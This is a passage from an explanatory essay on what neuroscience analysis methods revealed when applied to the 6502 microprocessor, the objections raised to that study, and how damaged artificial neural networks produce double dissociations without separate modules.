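A faulty transistor can stop just one game because games use the chip's instructions differently. For example, if Pitfall copied a number from one register to another while starting up and the other two games did not, a fault in the copying circuit would stop only Pitfall. The circuit's function would still be copying, and a fourth game that used the same instruction would fail too.

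The counts themselves show how little is specific to each game. Adding up the failures gives

(3 × 1,560 + 2 × 200 + 186) / 3 ≈ 1,755

transistors that each game needs on average. Only 62 of these, about 3.5%, are needed by that game alone. The number of apparently specialised transistors also depends on how many games the researchers happen to test. If they had left out one of the three, they would have lost 62 of the 186 on average. But about 133 of the 200 transistors that stopped two games would now have seemed to stop only one. The total would have risen to about 257, with no change to the chip.

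The 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no observed effect are not necessarily idle. The test would have missed any fault that ruined the picture or crashed the game after the first frame, and any fault in a circuit that the games don't use while starting up.

Jonas and Kording thought lesions would have been more informative if the processor had performed a single operation, such as one kind of arithmetic, at every step. Failures could then have helped identify the circuits for that operation. They expected larger lesions, such as removing the whole graphics chip, to reveal a rough division of labour, but they objected to calling this understanding.

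### Brightness and single transistors

To compare transistors with neurons, the study treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal. The resulting sequences looked surprisingly like recordings from neurons.

They then plotted tuning curves, as if the processor were part of an animal's visual system. For each pixel that the console drew in Space Invaders, they recorded its brightness and counted how often each transistor had spiked over the previous 100 time steps. They chose this game because it sampled the range of brightness most evenly, although each game uses only a few colours. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single preferred brightness and might have been reported as brightness detectors if they had been found in a real brain, while others had more complicated curves.

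None of the paper's five example transistors has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. For instance, if the program does more arithmetic before drawing a bright part of the screen than before a dark one, a transistor in an adder will appear tuned to bright pixels. The correlation is real, so a researcher could use the transistor's activity to predict brightness, but would be wrong to conclude that the transistor controls it.

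### Words made of spikes

A tuning curve describes one transistor at a time, so the researchers next looked for coordination within a group. They picked 64 transistors at random from those with roughly average activity and recorded their activity during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. For each short time window, they marked a transistor 1 if it spiked and 0 if it didn't. The 64 digits form a "spike word" that describes the whole group in that window.

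Most pairs of transistors showed little or no correlation, but a model that treated transistors as independent badly failed to predict how many would switch together. Jonas and Kording showed this by comparing the numbers of spikes per word in the data with those in a shuffled version that removed any coordination.

A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose each of 64 transistors spikes independently in 5% of windows, except that once in every thousand windows all 64 spike at once. The correlation between any two is only about 0.02. But if the transistors were always independent, all 64 would spike together about once in 10⁸³ windows rather than once in a thousand.

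Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination across groups in real neurons, and often expect it to reveal something about how the neurons interact. The chip produces much the same statistics with very simple interactions, so the pattern is poor evidence for any particular kind of interaction. It correctly indicates that something coordinates the transistors, but that could be a common clock, a shared instruction or direct connections between them.

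### Rhythms in parts of the chip

Electrodes in the brain often record the local field potential, the combined activity of many cells near the tip. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of transistors around several points on the chip. They gave nearer transistors more weight, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 micrometres, and smoothed the result over four time steps. The chip is only about 4 millimetres across, so each average covers a sizeable part of it.

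The signals looked much like brain signals. Different regions had different rhythms, and power roughly followed a power law, falling in proportion to 1/f^α, where f is frequency and α is a constant. If α is 1, doubling the frequency halves the power. The researchers had expected sharper peaks at particular frequencies. Many neuroscientists take a power law as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system settles by itself at the boundary between orderly and disorderly activity. That is very hard to believe of a processor designed to follow instructions in sequence.

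The rhythms do correspond to repeated activity in the chip, but their frequencies are of little use for understanding how it processes information. A program that repeats a loop every 20 microseconds would produce a 50-kilohertz rhythm in every region the loop uses. Adding a few instructions to the loop would lower the frequency without changing how the circuits work. It would make little sense to model the chip's regions as coupled oscillators, which influence each other through their rhythms, though neuroscientists often model brain regions this way.

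### Granger causality

The same regional signals served for a test of functional connectivity. The two predictions that Granger causality compares can be written as equations. From the past of Y alone:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₚYₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

With the past of X added:

Yₜ = b₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚYₜ₋ₚ + c₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + cₚXₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

Here p is the number of past time steps in each model, the a's, b's and c's are weights that the analyst fits to the data, and e and u are the errors that remain. The standard measure of influence from X to Y is

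F(X→Y) = ln(variance of e / variance of u)

If X doesn't help, the two variances are equal and F is 0. If including X reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.8, F is about 0.22.

Jonas and Kording used the conditional version, which includes the past of the other recorded regions in both models. This helps to rule out indirect routes. If X affects Y only through Z, the past of Z already accounts for the effect, so the analyst doesn't draw a separate arrow from X to Y. They recorded five regions: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, some of the registers and part of the accumulator. For each game they used 100 one-millisecond stretches, and they set p to 20 after trying values from 1 to 31.

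| Finding | Truth |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Correct |
| The decoder influences the registers | Correct |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | Wrong: they work independently |
| The accumulator doesn't influence the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong: it does |

This analysis came closer than the other six to a diagram of how information moves through the chip, and several of its arrows are right, but a researcher without the schematics couldn't tell which ones. The false link in the decoder may well have a common cause, since both parts receive the same instruction. The register that holds that instruction was not among the five recorded regions, so the conditional version couldn't take it into account. The missing link in Pitfall could be a path that the game rarely uses, which would leave little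 trace in the activity even though the wires are there.

Even a perfect set of arrows would leave much about the chip unexplained. An arrow from the registers to the accumulator doesn't show whether the chip is copying a number, adding it or comparing it with another.

### Six patterns from 3,510 transistors

For the last analysis, Jonas and Kording used every transistor at once, as some neuroscientists now do with nearly all the neurons in a small animal. They reduced the recordings to a few shared patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation. The method starts from a table X with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and looks for two smaller tables, W and H, whose product comes as close as possible to X:

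minimise ‖X − WH‖², with no negative numbers in W or H

Each row of H is a pattern of activity over time, and each row of W lists how much of each pattern is in one transistor's activity. If a transistor's row in W is (2, 0.5), its activity is roughly twice the first pattern plus half the second. Because W and H have no negative entries, the patterns can't cancel each other out, which often makes them easier to interpret as parts of a whole.

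They applied this to 100,000 time steps using six patterns, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. The original table has 351 million entries, and W and H together have about 621,000, so the summary is about 565 times smaller.

To interpret the patterns, the researchers correlated each one with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip is known, and reported the clearest matches. One pattern closely followed one phase of the chip's two-phase clock, a second followed the opposite phase, and a third followed the read/write line, which switches between reading and writing memory. The analysis picked up these signals from transistor activity alone.

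When a pattern in brain data matches a variable such as an animal's position, researchers usually conclude that the variable matters to how the brain works. The same conclusion would be true of the chip, which does depend on its clock and its read/write line, but it would not be very informative. The clock ticks the same way whatever the chip is doing, and the read/write line changes whenever any program stores a result. Neither explains how the chip adds two numbers or selects its next instruction. The researchers also needed a list of the chip's internal signals to identify the patterns. Neuroscientists can compare their patterns with what an animal sees and does, but they have no such list for the brain.

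Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons why the method didn't reveal more. The data covered only the games' startup, so it missed much of what the chip can do. The method adds patterns together, but transistors combine signals in ways that addition can't capture. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. A flat set of six patterns also can't represent the chip's hierarchy of parts within parts.

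### Conclusions and remedies

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods revealed real structure in the chip but didn't lead to a satisfying understanding of it. They had complete, noise-free data from a system with far fewer kinds of parts than a brain, and could repeat any experiment as often as they liked. More data of the same kind would not have helped, and they doubt it will be enough for neuroscience. They write that neuroscientists studying the chip "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking", not that it is beyond them. In the paper's summary for general readers, they limit the criticism to methods "used naïvely".

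Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways and that readers should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other. A neuron typically has far more inputs than a transistor, brains do much more in parallel, and evolution doesn't design things the way a small team of engineers does. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on a brain.

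The first proposed remedy is better experiments that would isolate one computation from the rest. On the chip, that could mean controlling exactly which instruction the processor is carrying out at the time of a lesion. It could also mean cutting a region off from its surroundings and controlling its inputs, much as neuroscientists do with a slice of brain tissue kept alive in a dish.

They also want better theories, which could have helped an investigator know to look for adders. Krauss and Schilling later made the same point. But the number of possible theories of the brain is enormous. Researchers may eventually find the right one by proposing ideas and rejecting those that fail if the brain is simple enough for a person to guess how it works, but otherwise they may never find it this way.

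Jonas and Kording call for analysis methods that search explicitly for hierarchical structure, or that combine recordings from several different processors so that a pattern found in only one chip running one game would count for less. They would like neuroscience to give more recognition to people who develop such methods, perhaps in a field with its own funding, as biology did with bioinformatics. They also propose testing methods on the 6502, since a method that is good enough for the brain ought to work on a simple processor first.

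## Objections to the microprocessor study and replies

Jonas presented the study at a workshop at MIT before it was published. Some people in the audience said they had once had the same idea, while others complained that he was stretching the analogy and attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field believed but hadn't said out loud. The critics mostly argue either that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain or that Jonas and Kording didn't test the methods fairly.

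### Brains are not processors

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A brain can respond differently to the same situation, while engineers build a processor to respond the same way every time. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and evolution has specialised brains for particular tasks, such as spotting an angry face. Sejnowski saw no reason to expect methods for one to work on the other. Gaël Varoquaux, a French machine-learning specialist, pointed out in The Economist's *Through a glass, darkly* (2017) that the 6502 works through its instructions one after another, whereas a brain does many things at once.

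Jonas and Kording had listed many of these differences themselves, and argued that several of them should make the chip easier to analyse. Its transistors are all of one kind and behave without randomness. The difference in redundancy also makes the chip easier to analyse, at least with lesions. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a public question session on Reddit, Jonas said the biggest problem with lesions in complex animals is how well their nervous systems adapt and recover, which the processor can't do. A lesion method that struggles on the processor is therefore unlikely to do better on a nervous system that adapts and recovers.

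The methods could work better on brains than on the 6502 because brains are more parallel and modular. The 6502 does its arithmetic in one small unit, so the same transistors may work on a player's score and a barrel's position in a game within a fraction of a second, and their average activity mixes these jobs. If each job in a brain has its own group of cells, a cell's activity could reveal much more about what it does. Jonas and Kording concede that tuning curves are arguably more justified in brains for this reason. But they suspect that the brain's neat division into areas may be an illusion, because detailed studies of single areas have found very varied responses.

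Varoquaux also pointed to progress, such as a reasonable understanding of how parts of the visual system categorise lines and shapes. Jonas accepted this, and compared neuroscience to the Human Genome Project, which produced useful data but not the leap in understanding that people had hoped for. If the methods have worked on the visual system, their failure on a chip can't show that they fail everywhere. But on the chip they produced brain-like results that would have misled anyone who interpreted them in the usual way, so neuroscientists who rely on that interpretation need a separate reason to think it holds for brains.

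*Testing our tools* (2016), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, answers the objection by arguing that if a digital chip produces data so similar to a brain's, people who say brains are nothing like digital computers need better arguments than they usually give. That seems fair, but the similarity doesn't show that brains are digital computers either. It may only mean that these measures don't distinguish the two.

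### Software and hardware

Sejnowski also objected that a computer's programs are separate from its circuits, while in the brain "the software is the hardware" and learning changes the connections. Donkey Kong is a list of instructions stored outside the processor. Nobody designed any of the processor's transistors for that game, so a search for one dedicated to it could not succeed.

*Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, argues on engineering grounds that brains probably rely more on dedicated hardware than general-purpose processors do. A general-purpose processor can imitate other machines because it is so fast, roughly a million times faster than a nervous system by the post's estimate. Engineers whose hardware was a million times slower would have to build important functions directly into the circuits.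 The post also notes that damage to one brain region very often removes a specific ability.

A reader's comment under the post compares the chip to a computer simulating a neural network one unit at a time. Every simulated unit depends on the same transistors, so breaking one transistor could affect them all. The closest biological equivalent would be removing a gene from every neuron rather than removing a single neuron.

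*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's essay with a 2026 update, offers a possible explanation for why the methods of neuroscience find more interpretable patterns in trained networks, including large language models (LLMs, the networks behind chatbots), than in the 6502. Engineers design each layer of a computer so that the other layers can ignore its internal details. Brains and artificial networks learn by gradually adjusting connections throughout the system, which the essay suggests ties their internal activity more closely to the outside world. But Jonas and Kording could compare their brightness-tuned transistors with the chip's known design, which showed how misleading the tuning was. Researchers usually can't check an interpretable unit in a language model this way.

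According to SelfAwarePatterns, Jonas replies that nobody can be sure the brain isn't running a vast layer of software too. The blogger accepts this but thinks the evidence from brain damage suggests otherwise. However, that evidence mostly concerns large regions, while Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time. They expected that disabling the whole graphics chip would roughly separate functions, and in Brown's tale, hammer blows to whole components show which one the computer needs for video. We would therefore expect a large lesion to cause a specific loss in a computer as well as in a brain.

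The software objection explains why the chip had no transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong, but it doesn't justify inferring from the lesions that such transistors exist, as a neuroscientist might have done. Lesions that stop only one game would look the same whether the damaged parts were dedicated to that game or shared with others. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs to know something else about how the system is organised.

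*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* takes the software comparison much further. It argues that the running code is the real cause of the chip's behaviour. By analogy, the brain might only be a channel for the mind, so lesion studies can't establish that the two are identical. But the chip offers little support for a mind beyond the brain, because a game's code is a physical pattern in a memory chip, which researchers could record or damage just as they can the processor.

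### A program that only adds

SelfAwarePatterns recommends testing how lesions affect the chip's general computing abilities instead of its games. Jonas and Kording suggested using a single repeated operation, which would be a simple case of this approach.

Suppose the processor runs a program that only adds pairs of numbers, and a researcher checks every answer. One lesion holds the carry from the twos column to the fours column of the binary sum at 0. Another holds the fours digit of the answer at 0.

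| Sum | Undamaged chip | Carry into the fours column fixed at 0 | Fours digit of the answer fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 + 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both lesions make some answers too small by 4, but they affect different sums. The carry lesion causes an error whenever the last two binary digits of each number, read as a number from 0 to 3, add up to 4 or more, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations. The digit lesion causes an error whenever the correct answer has a 1 in the fours column, or about half the time. By testing enough sums, the researcher could tell the two lesions apart and predict which answers each would get wrong. The original experiment recorded only whether each game drew its first frame, which would depend on whether the game computed one of the affected sums while starting up.

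The adding program still needs the clock and the instruction decoder, so many lesions outside the adder would stop the program. The researcher could often distinguish these from adder lesions, which would produce wrong answers rather than none. But an adder fault could also crash the program, because the 6502 uses its arithmetic unit to calculate some memory addresses. The researcher would also need to suspect that the chip uses binary before learning much about how it adds from the repeated error of 4.

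Scoring the answers also weakens the contrast that Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* draws between brains and computers. Benster describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. The effects on swimming varied, and the fish swam more often after losing an area that researchers had thought important for swimming. Benster says that computers, by contrast, either crash or run, and suggests that mapping modules may therefore be more informative in brains. But damage to the adder would also have partial effects if researchers checked the sums, so part of the contrast comes from the pass-or-fail test that Jonas and Kording chose.

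### A fair trial for the methods

In the Reddit session, Jonas said that one response to the paper was that it showed he was a bad experimentalist. Many other researchers agreed with its criticism of other methods but thought it was unfair to the method they used themselves.

Jonas and Kording partly accept the charge, since they say they tested the "naïve use" of the methods. *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, a set of slides from a talk on their work, suggests improvements. Lesion studies could target particular instructions and turn parts on as well as off. Researchers could compute tuning curves by running many programs and relating transistor activity to the instructions instead of the screen. The method that found six patterns would need far more data from more varied states. The slides have only "No idea!" for a group of methods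 that includes Granger causality.

Jonas and Kording defend their use of games, which they treated as the chip's equivalent of natural behaviour, by pointing out that neuroscientists face similar limits. Researchers can't load a custom program into an animal, and even simple laboratory tasks usually involve attention and several senses. This is a reasonable defence of using games, but a weaker one for analysing only how the games start up, because few neuroscientists would study an animal only while it was waking up.

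Benster proposes a more systematic experiment. Researchers would set the voltages on a single transistor and observe its output, then do the same for a few transistors to identify logic gates, and then for larger circuits such as adders. The wiring diagram would show how the pieces fit together. The microprocessor's adder takes two eight-digit binary numbers and a carry, so it has 17 inputs and 131,072 possible input combinations. At one combination per clock cycle, Jonas and Kording's simulator could run them all in just over two minutes.

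This works only if the researcher knows where the adder begins and ends. If the chosen region included half the adder and part of a register, the results would be accurate but hard to interpret. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules can describe it.

### How much the methods had to deliver

Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, agreed with Jonas and Kording that more data wouldn't be enough. But he told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that one group's failure doesn't mean a whole field will fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. SelfAwarePatterns warns against treating understanding as all or nothing. An engineer's account of a whole processor is a lot to expect from any single method.

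Jonas and Kording chose that standard because many students learn it, which makes it easy to see how far an analysis falls short. They hoped the methods would at least guide them towards such an account. Some neuroscientists also claim more than their methods can support. Kording said on Reddit that every experimentalist he had talked to about functional connectivity wanted to interpret it as showing causes, although the statisticians who develop these methods know that it doesn't.

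Engineers don't have an agreed standard either. *A survey of algorithmic methods in IC reverse engineering* (2021), which covers ways to work out the design of finished chips, notes that the problem has no formal definition and that researchers have different goals. Gurushankar and Grover let the investigator choose the goal, which is a desired change to the circuit's behaviour. They prove that no procedure can achieve such a goal for every system, using Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can determine for every possible program whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Their proof rules out a universal method, but it doesn't justify a method's failure on one particular chip.

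By a more lenient standard, some of the methods did fairly well. HackSpace's *how is your brain like a microprocessor* counts the two-phase clock, the read/write signal and two of the correct Granger links among the more insightful results. Together with the transistor groups from the wiring analysis, these results suggest a machine that runs on a clock, reads and writes memory, and has a decoder that influences registers, which influence an accumulator. Jonas and Kording judged each method separately and didn't try to combine the results in this way.

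However, a researcher without the schematics would have struggled to produce even this sketch, because Jonas and Kording placed their recording sites over circuits whose functions they already knew. The sketch would also have included the false link inside the decoder. A post on the blog The Elusive Self, quoted in Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…*, judged most of the analyses either misleading or trivial. That seems fair for most of them, but the correct links from the decoder were neither misleading nor trivial.

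Jonas and Kording tried only one method of analysing the chip's wiring, on one region of the chip, and later accounts can make the result sound more complete than it was. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), for example, says "The methods failed anyway" and treats the chip as the clearest demonstration that a wiring diagram doesn't reveal what a system computes.

### No positive control

Jonas and Kording had no positive control, because they didn't show that any method could recover the chip's organisation from their data. In medical testing, a laboratory can run a test on a sample it knows to be positive, and if the test misses it, a negative result on another sample means little. The lack of a positive control is a serious limitation of the study, though the critics discussed here don't raise it directly. It makes it hard to tell whether a method failed because it was unsuitable, because the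 data covered only startup, or because no method could have succeeded with those data.

The wiring analysis is a partial exception, since it had already found the right groups in artificial wiring that matched its assumptions. Chip engineers' work is also evidence that people can work out functions from wiring. CCC's *reverse engineering mos 6502*, a talk to a hacker conference, described new insights from the Visual6502 reconstruction, including how the chip handles "illegal" opcodes, instruction codes that its makers left out of the official instruction set but that it acts on anyway. The survey of chip reverse engineering describes a stage of work that starts with a map of logic gates and aims for a partial or full understanding of the chip's function. But engineers already know about gates, adders and registers, and Jonas and Kording said neuroscientists need this kind of theory. These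 examples also rely on the wiring, so they don't show that recordings of activity alone would be enough.

Jonas told Communications of the ACM that the team hoped to extend the analysis to much larger designs, such as the RISC-V processors developed at Berkeley. Kording later returned to the 6502 in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022), which trained an algorithm on data with known causal links instead of designing its rules by hand. The algorithm identified causal links on the chip more accurately than Granger causality did. But this training requires many known answers, which neuroscientists rarely have for a brain, and a list of causal links still wouldn't explain how the chip adds. The adding experiment would need only the existing simulation of the chip and a short program.

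## Double dissociations from damaged networks without modules

When Jonas and Kording disabled the 6502's transistors one at a time, some lesions stopped only Donkey Kong and others stopped only Space Invaders. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking and behaviour, call this pattern a double dissociation. One damaged system fails task 1 but not task 2, and another fails task 2 but not task 1. Many neuropsychologists have treated this pattern as their best evidence that the mind has separate modules for the two tasks. Researchers have tested this inference by damaging connectionist networks, which are artificial neural networks built as models of the mind. They know a network's full wiring, so they can check whether it has separate modules.

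### From two patients to two modules

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a double dissociation in the reading of two brain-damaged patients, CAV and PW. CAV could read 55% of abstract words, such as "justice", but only 36% of concrete words, such as "table". PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. A natural explanation is that the brain handles the meanings of abstract and concrete words in separate modules, and that each patient suffered damage mainly to one of them.

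A module here is a component that makes a somewhat independent contribution to the mind and that damage can impair by itself. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the argument from double dissociations to modules back to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who argued in 1955 that one patient isn't enough evidence. If damage to the temporal lobes impairs a person's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, the same region may serve both senses, with sight more vulnerable. A second patient with damage elsewhere, whose ability is impaired by touch but not by sight, counts against that explanation. Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" requires this pattern, called a double dissociation.

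The argument also relies on the assumption that brain damage removes components without adding new ones, so the undamaged components keep working much as before. Gregory had questioned this by saying that removing a part from a radio leaves a modified system.

### Resource artefacts

Two patients can each do better on a different task even if a single system performs both. Suppose one system reads every word, and damage reduces some resource it needs, such as the number of working connections. Suppose also that as damage increases, the ability to read concrete words declines steadily, while the ability to read abstract words holds up at first and then drops sharply. The first two rows of the table show two imaginary patients whose reading works this way.

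| Patient | Abstract words read | Concrete words read |
|---|---|---|
| A, with 60% of the resource left | 90% | 60% |
| B, with 30% of the resource left | 10% | 30% |
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

Patient A reads abstract words better than concrete ones, and patient B does the reverse, but A reads more words of both kinds than B. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact, because the patients differ only in how much of the same resource they have left.

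CAV and PW instead show a crossover, in which CAV read more abstract words than PW but fewer concrete words. A single resource can't explain this if having more of it never makes reading worse, because whichever of them had more should have read at least as many words of both kinds as the other. So if the two read equally well before their injuries, and the differences are too large to be due to chance, their damage must differ in more than its amount.

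That still doesn't mean each kind of word has its own module. Davies describes a system with two modules that both contribute to both tasks. If task 1 relies more on the first module and task 2 on the second, partial damage to one or the other can produce a crossover. Davies also quotes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice that involves no modules. One person might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and another might have the reverse, even though the cells that respond to these positions belong to one continuous map.

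### A network that reads by meaning

In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) offered an explanation of CAV and PW that doesn't need separate stores for abstract and concrete words. Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder, caused by brain damage, in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Most people with the disorder read concrete words better than abstract ones, as PW did.

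Plaut and Shallice's network receives a word's letters through 32 input units. These connect through 10 hidden units to 98 units that represent features of meaning, which connect through 10 more hidden units to 61 units for speech sounds. The meaning units also exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units, and the sound units have another 10. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words until it settled on the right meaning and pronunciation for each.

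The clean-up units and the meaning units form a recurrent loop, and activity in the meaning units settles over several steps into a stable pattern, called an attractor. This is often compared to a ball rolling to the bottom of a basin. After training, each word's meaning has its own basin. The direct path from the letters only has to put the activity somewhere in the right basin, and the clean-up units then bring it to the attractor.

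Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, following earlier theories that concrete words have richer meanings. Suppose a concrete word has 16 features and an abstract word has 4, and damage to the direct path stops half of each word's features from switching on. The concrete word's 8 remaining features probably fit only one of the 40 words, so the clean-up units can restore the rest. The abstract word's 2 remaining features may fit several words, so the network is more likely to settle on the wrong one or on none.

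Damage to the clean-up path has the opposite effect. Concrete words have many features, which give the clean-up units more information to use. During training, the network therefore comes to rely on clean-up more for concrete words than for abstract words, which depend more on the direct path. As a result, damage to the clean-up path impairs the reading of concrete words more.

Damage to the direct path gave concrete words a larger advantage than abstract words gained from damage to the clean-up path, and the advantage for abstract words appeared only when that damage was severe. The patients show a similar imbalance. PW's scores on concrete and abstract words differ by 54 percentage points and CAV's by 19, and Plaut and Shallice knew of no patient besides CAV who read abstract words better.

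Every word uses both paths, and neither path is specialised for abstract or concrete words. A neuropsychologist who knew only how the damaged networks read could correctly infer that the system has two parts with different jobs. But the obvious description, that one part handles abstract words and the other handles concrete words, would be wrong.

The network also gives reason to doubt a related inference, that several symptoms imply several injuries. People with deep dyslexia nearly always make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals", as well as semantic ones, and earlier theories had trouble explaining why the two occur together. In the network, a single lesion almost anywhere produced both. Plaut and Shallice found the same combination in networks with different layouts and training methods, though each network was trained on at most 40 words.

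### Opposite deficits from damage at one site

Plaut studied the network again in 1995 and found that the site of a lesion predicts the deficit only on average. As Malharin and Magnuson (2023) explain in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, random damage to either path could produce either deficit, depending on which connections it removed. So two patients with opposite deficits might have damage of the same size in the same place.

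Plaut's network had seven groups of units and 13 sets of connections, which gave its parts many ways to specialise. Malharin and Magnuson used a much simpler network with two groups of units, one for a word's sounds and one for its meaning. One set of connections ran from sound to meaning, and another linked the meaning units to each other. They trained ten such networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set or the other.

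Damage to the connections from sound to meaning produced double dissociations at every level, but damage among the meaning units produced deficits only for concrete words. The second result fits Plaut and Shallice's explanation, because the connections among the meaning units do the clean-up in this design. Malharin and Magnuson describe this pattern as a division of labour, and even as partial modularity. So a network can develop some specialisation through training alone, although it still doesn't divide the two kinds of word between separate parts.

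### Why double dissociations vanish in larger networks

Small networks can produce misleading double dissociations for a less interesting reason. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy strings of eight binary digits, but to flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. For example, 11010110 stayed unchanged, but 11110110 became 11110001. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 followed the exception.

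| Damage | Errors on copied strings | Errors on flipped strings |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50% | 25% |
| Shrink all weights by the same factor | 0% | 96.9% |

The first two rows form a crossover, so a neuropsychologist might conclude that one unit is a module for flipping and the other a module for copying. According to Bullinaria and Chater, units like these have a large effect on the output but perform no identifiable function by themselves.

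In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater reported that such double dissociations disappear as networks grow. Bullinaria explains this by looking at how much each hidden unit contributes to an output unit. In the notation used earlier, hidden unit j contributes its activity xⱼ times the weight wⱼ of its connection. The contribution ratio compares this with the output unit's total input:

C = wⱼxⱼ / (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

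Suppose an output unit receives contributions of 5, −4 and 1 from three hidden units. These add up to 2, which switches the output on. The ratios of the contributions to the total are 2.5, −2 and 0.5. Removing the first hidden unit changes the total to −3 and switches the output off. If the same total of 2 came from a hundred contributions of 0.02, each ratio would be 0.01, and removing any one hidden unit would have little effect.

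Bullinaria measured 10,000 of these ratios in each of two networks trained on the same task. In the network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were much larger than the totals they belonged to, while in the one with 100, very few exceeded the total. Bullinaria concludes that researchers may need to use tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid these artefacts.

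Once the artefacts are gone, a single dissociation remains, in which damage spares regular items and harms irregular ones. It comes from how networks learn. In Bullinaria's model of reading aloud, training on "dint" improved performance on "tint" because both words need similar changes to the weights, while training on "pint", which has a different vowel sound, worsened it. Regular words reinforce one another, so the network learns them sooner and more securely, and they survive more damage.

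In 1993, Bullinaria and Chater raised a second possible explanation for why double dissociations disappear in large networks, which is that random damage could hide modules that exist. They imagined a network with 100 units for long multiplication, another 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. A lesion that removes 10 units at random misses the division module about 5% of the time. With 40 units removed, the chance falls to roughly one in 200,000. Nearly every sizeable lesion would therefore damage both modules, and a researcher would see no double dissociation. A stroke, by contrast, damages neighbouring tissue, so it could destroy one module and spare the other if each occupied its own region. The failure of large networks to show double dissociations is therefore weak evidence about what a brain without modules would do.

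### Common exceptions and rare rules

Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen (1997) challenged the claim about large networks in *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations*. Irregular English verbs such as "go" tend to be common, but Bullinaria and Chater's artificial tasks hadn't reflected this, so Gonnerman and colleagues repeated the simulations with frequencies taken from English past tenses. Even with 600 hidden units, lesions in rare cases harmed the regular items and spared the exceptions.

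Bullinaria attributes such results to a mixture of frequency and regularity effects. Items are more robust to damage if they are regular or if the network practices them often, so irregular items can outlast regular ones if they appear often enough in training. A 1993 model by Virginia Marchman lost regular verbs more easily than irregular ones. Bullinaria calls this a frequency effect because the model had seen irregular verbs up to 15 times as often.

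In 2005, Bullinaria produced a true crossover in a distributed network, one where no single unit matters much. The network had 100 hidden units and learned 200 regular and 20 irregular items. Bullinaria varied how often the irregular items appeared relative to the regular ones, and damaged the trained networks by removing either hidden units or connections. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often, a little damage of either kind harmed mostly regular items, and a lot of damage harmed mostly irregular ones.

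With only one kind of damage, that reversal would be a resource artefact. But removing units and removing connections reduced performance on regular and irregular items at different relative rates. To use made-up figures, one kind of damage might leave 40% of regular and 60% of irregular items correct, while a suitable amount of the other might leave 50% of regular and 40% of irregular items correct. This is a crossover, because each network does better than the other on one kind of item. Bullinaria had to balance frequency, regularity and type of damage carefully to produce a crossover.

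Bullinaria gives a reason to think this could happen in real languages. Speakers tend to forget rare irregular words or make them regular, so the irregular words that survive are mostly common. A language can therefore balance frequency against regularity without anyone arranging it.

An even clearer crossover comes from networks that learn under two different handicaps. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to produce past tenses, and it got every verb right. When they removed 80% of the connections before training, the network learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. In another version, they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending 60% of the time, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing the "d" in "loved". That version learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of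 exceptions. Because both handicaps affected learning, the example is more relevant to developmental disorders than to strokes in adults. McClelland and Lupyan also acknowledge that a real hearing problem would affect some exceptions.

### Unusual patients as the ends of a bell curve

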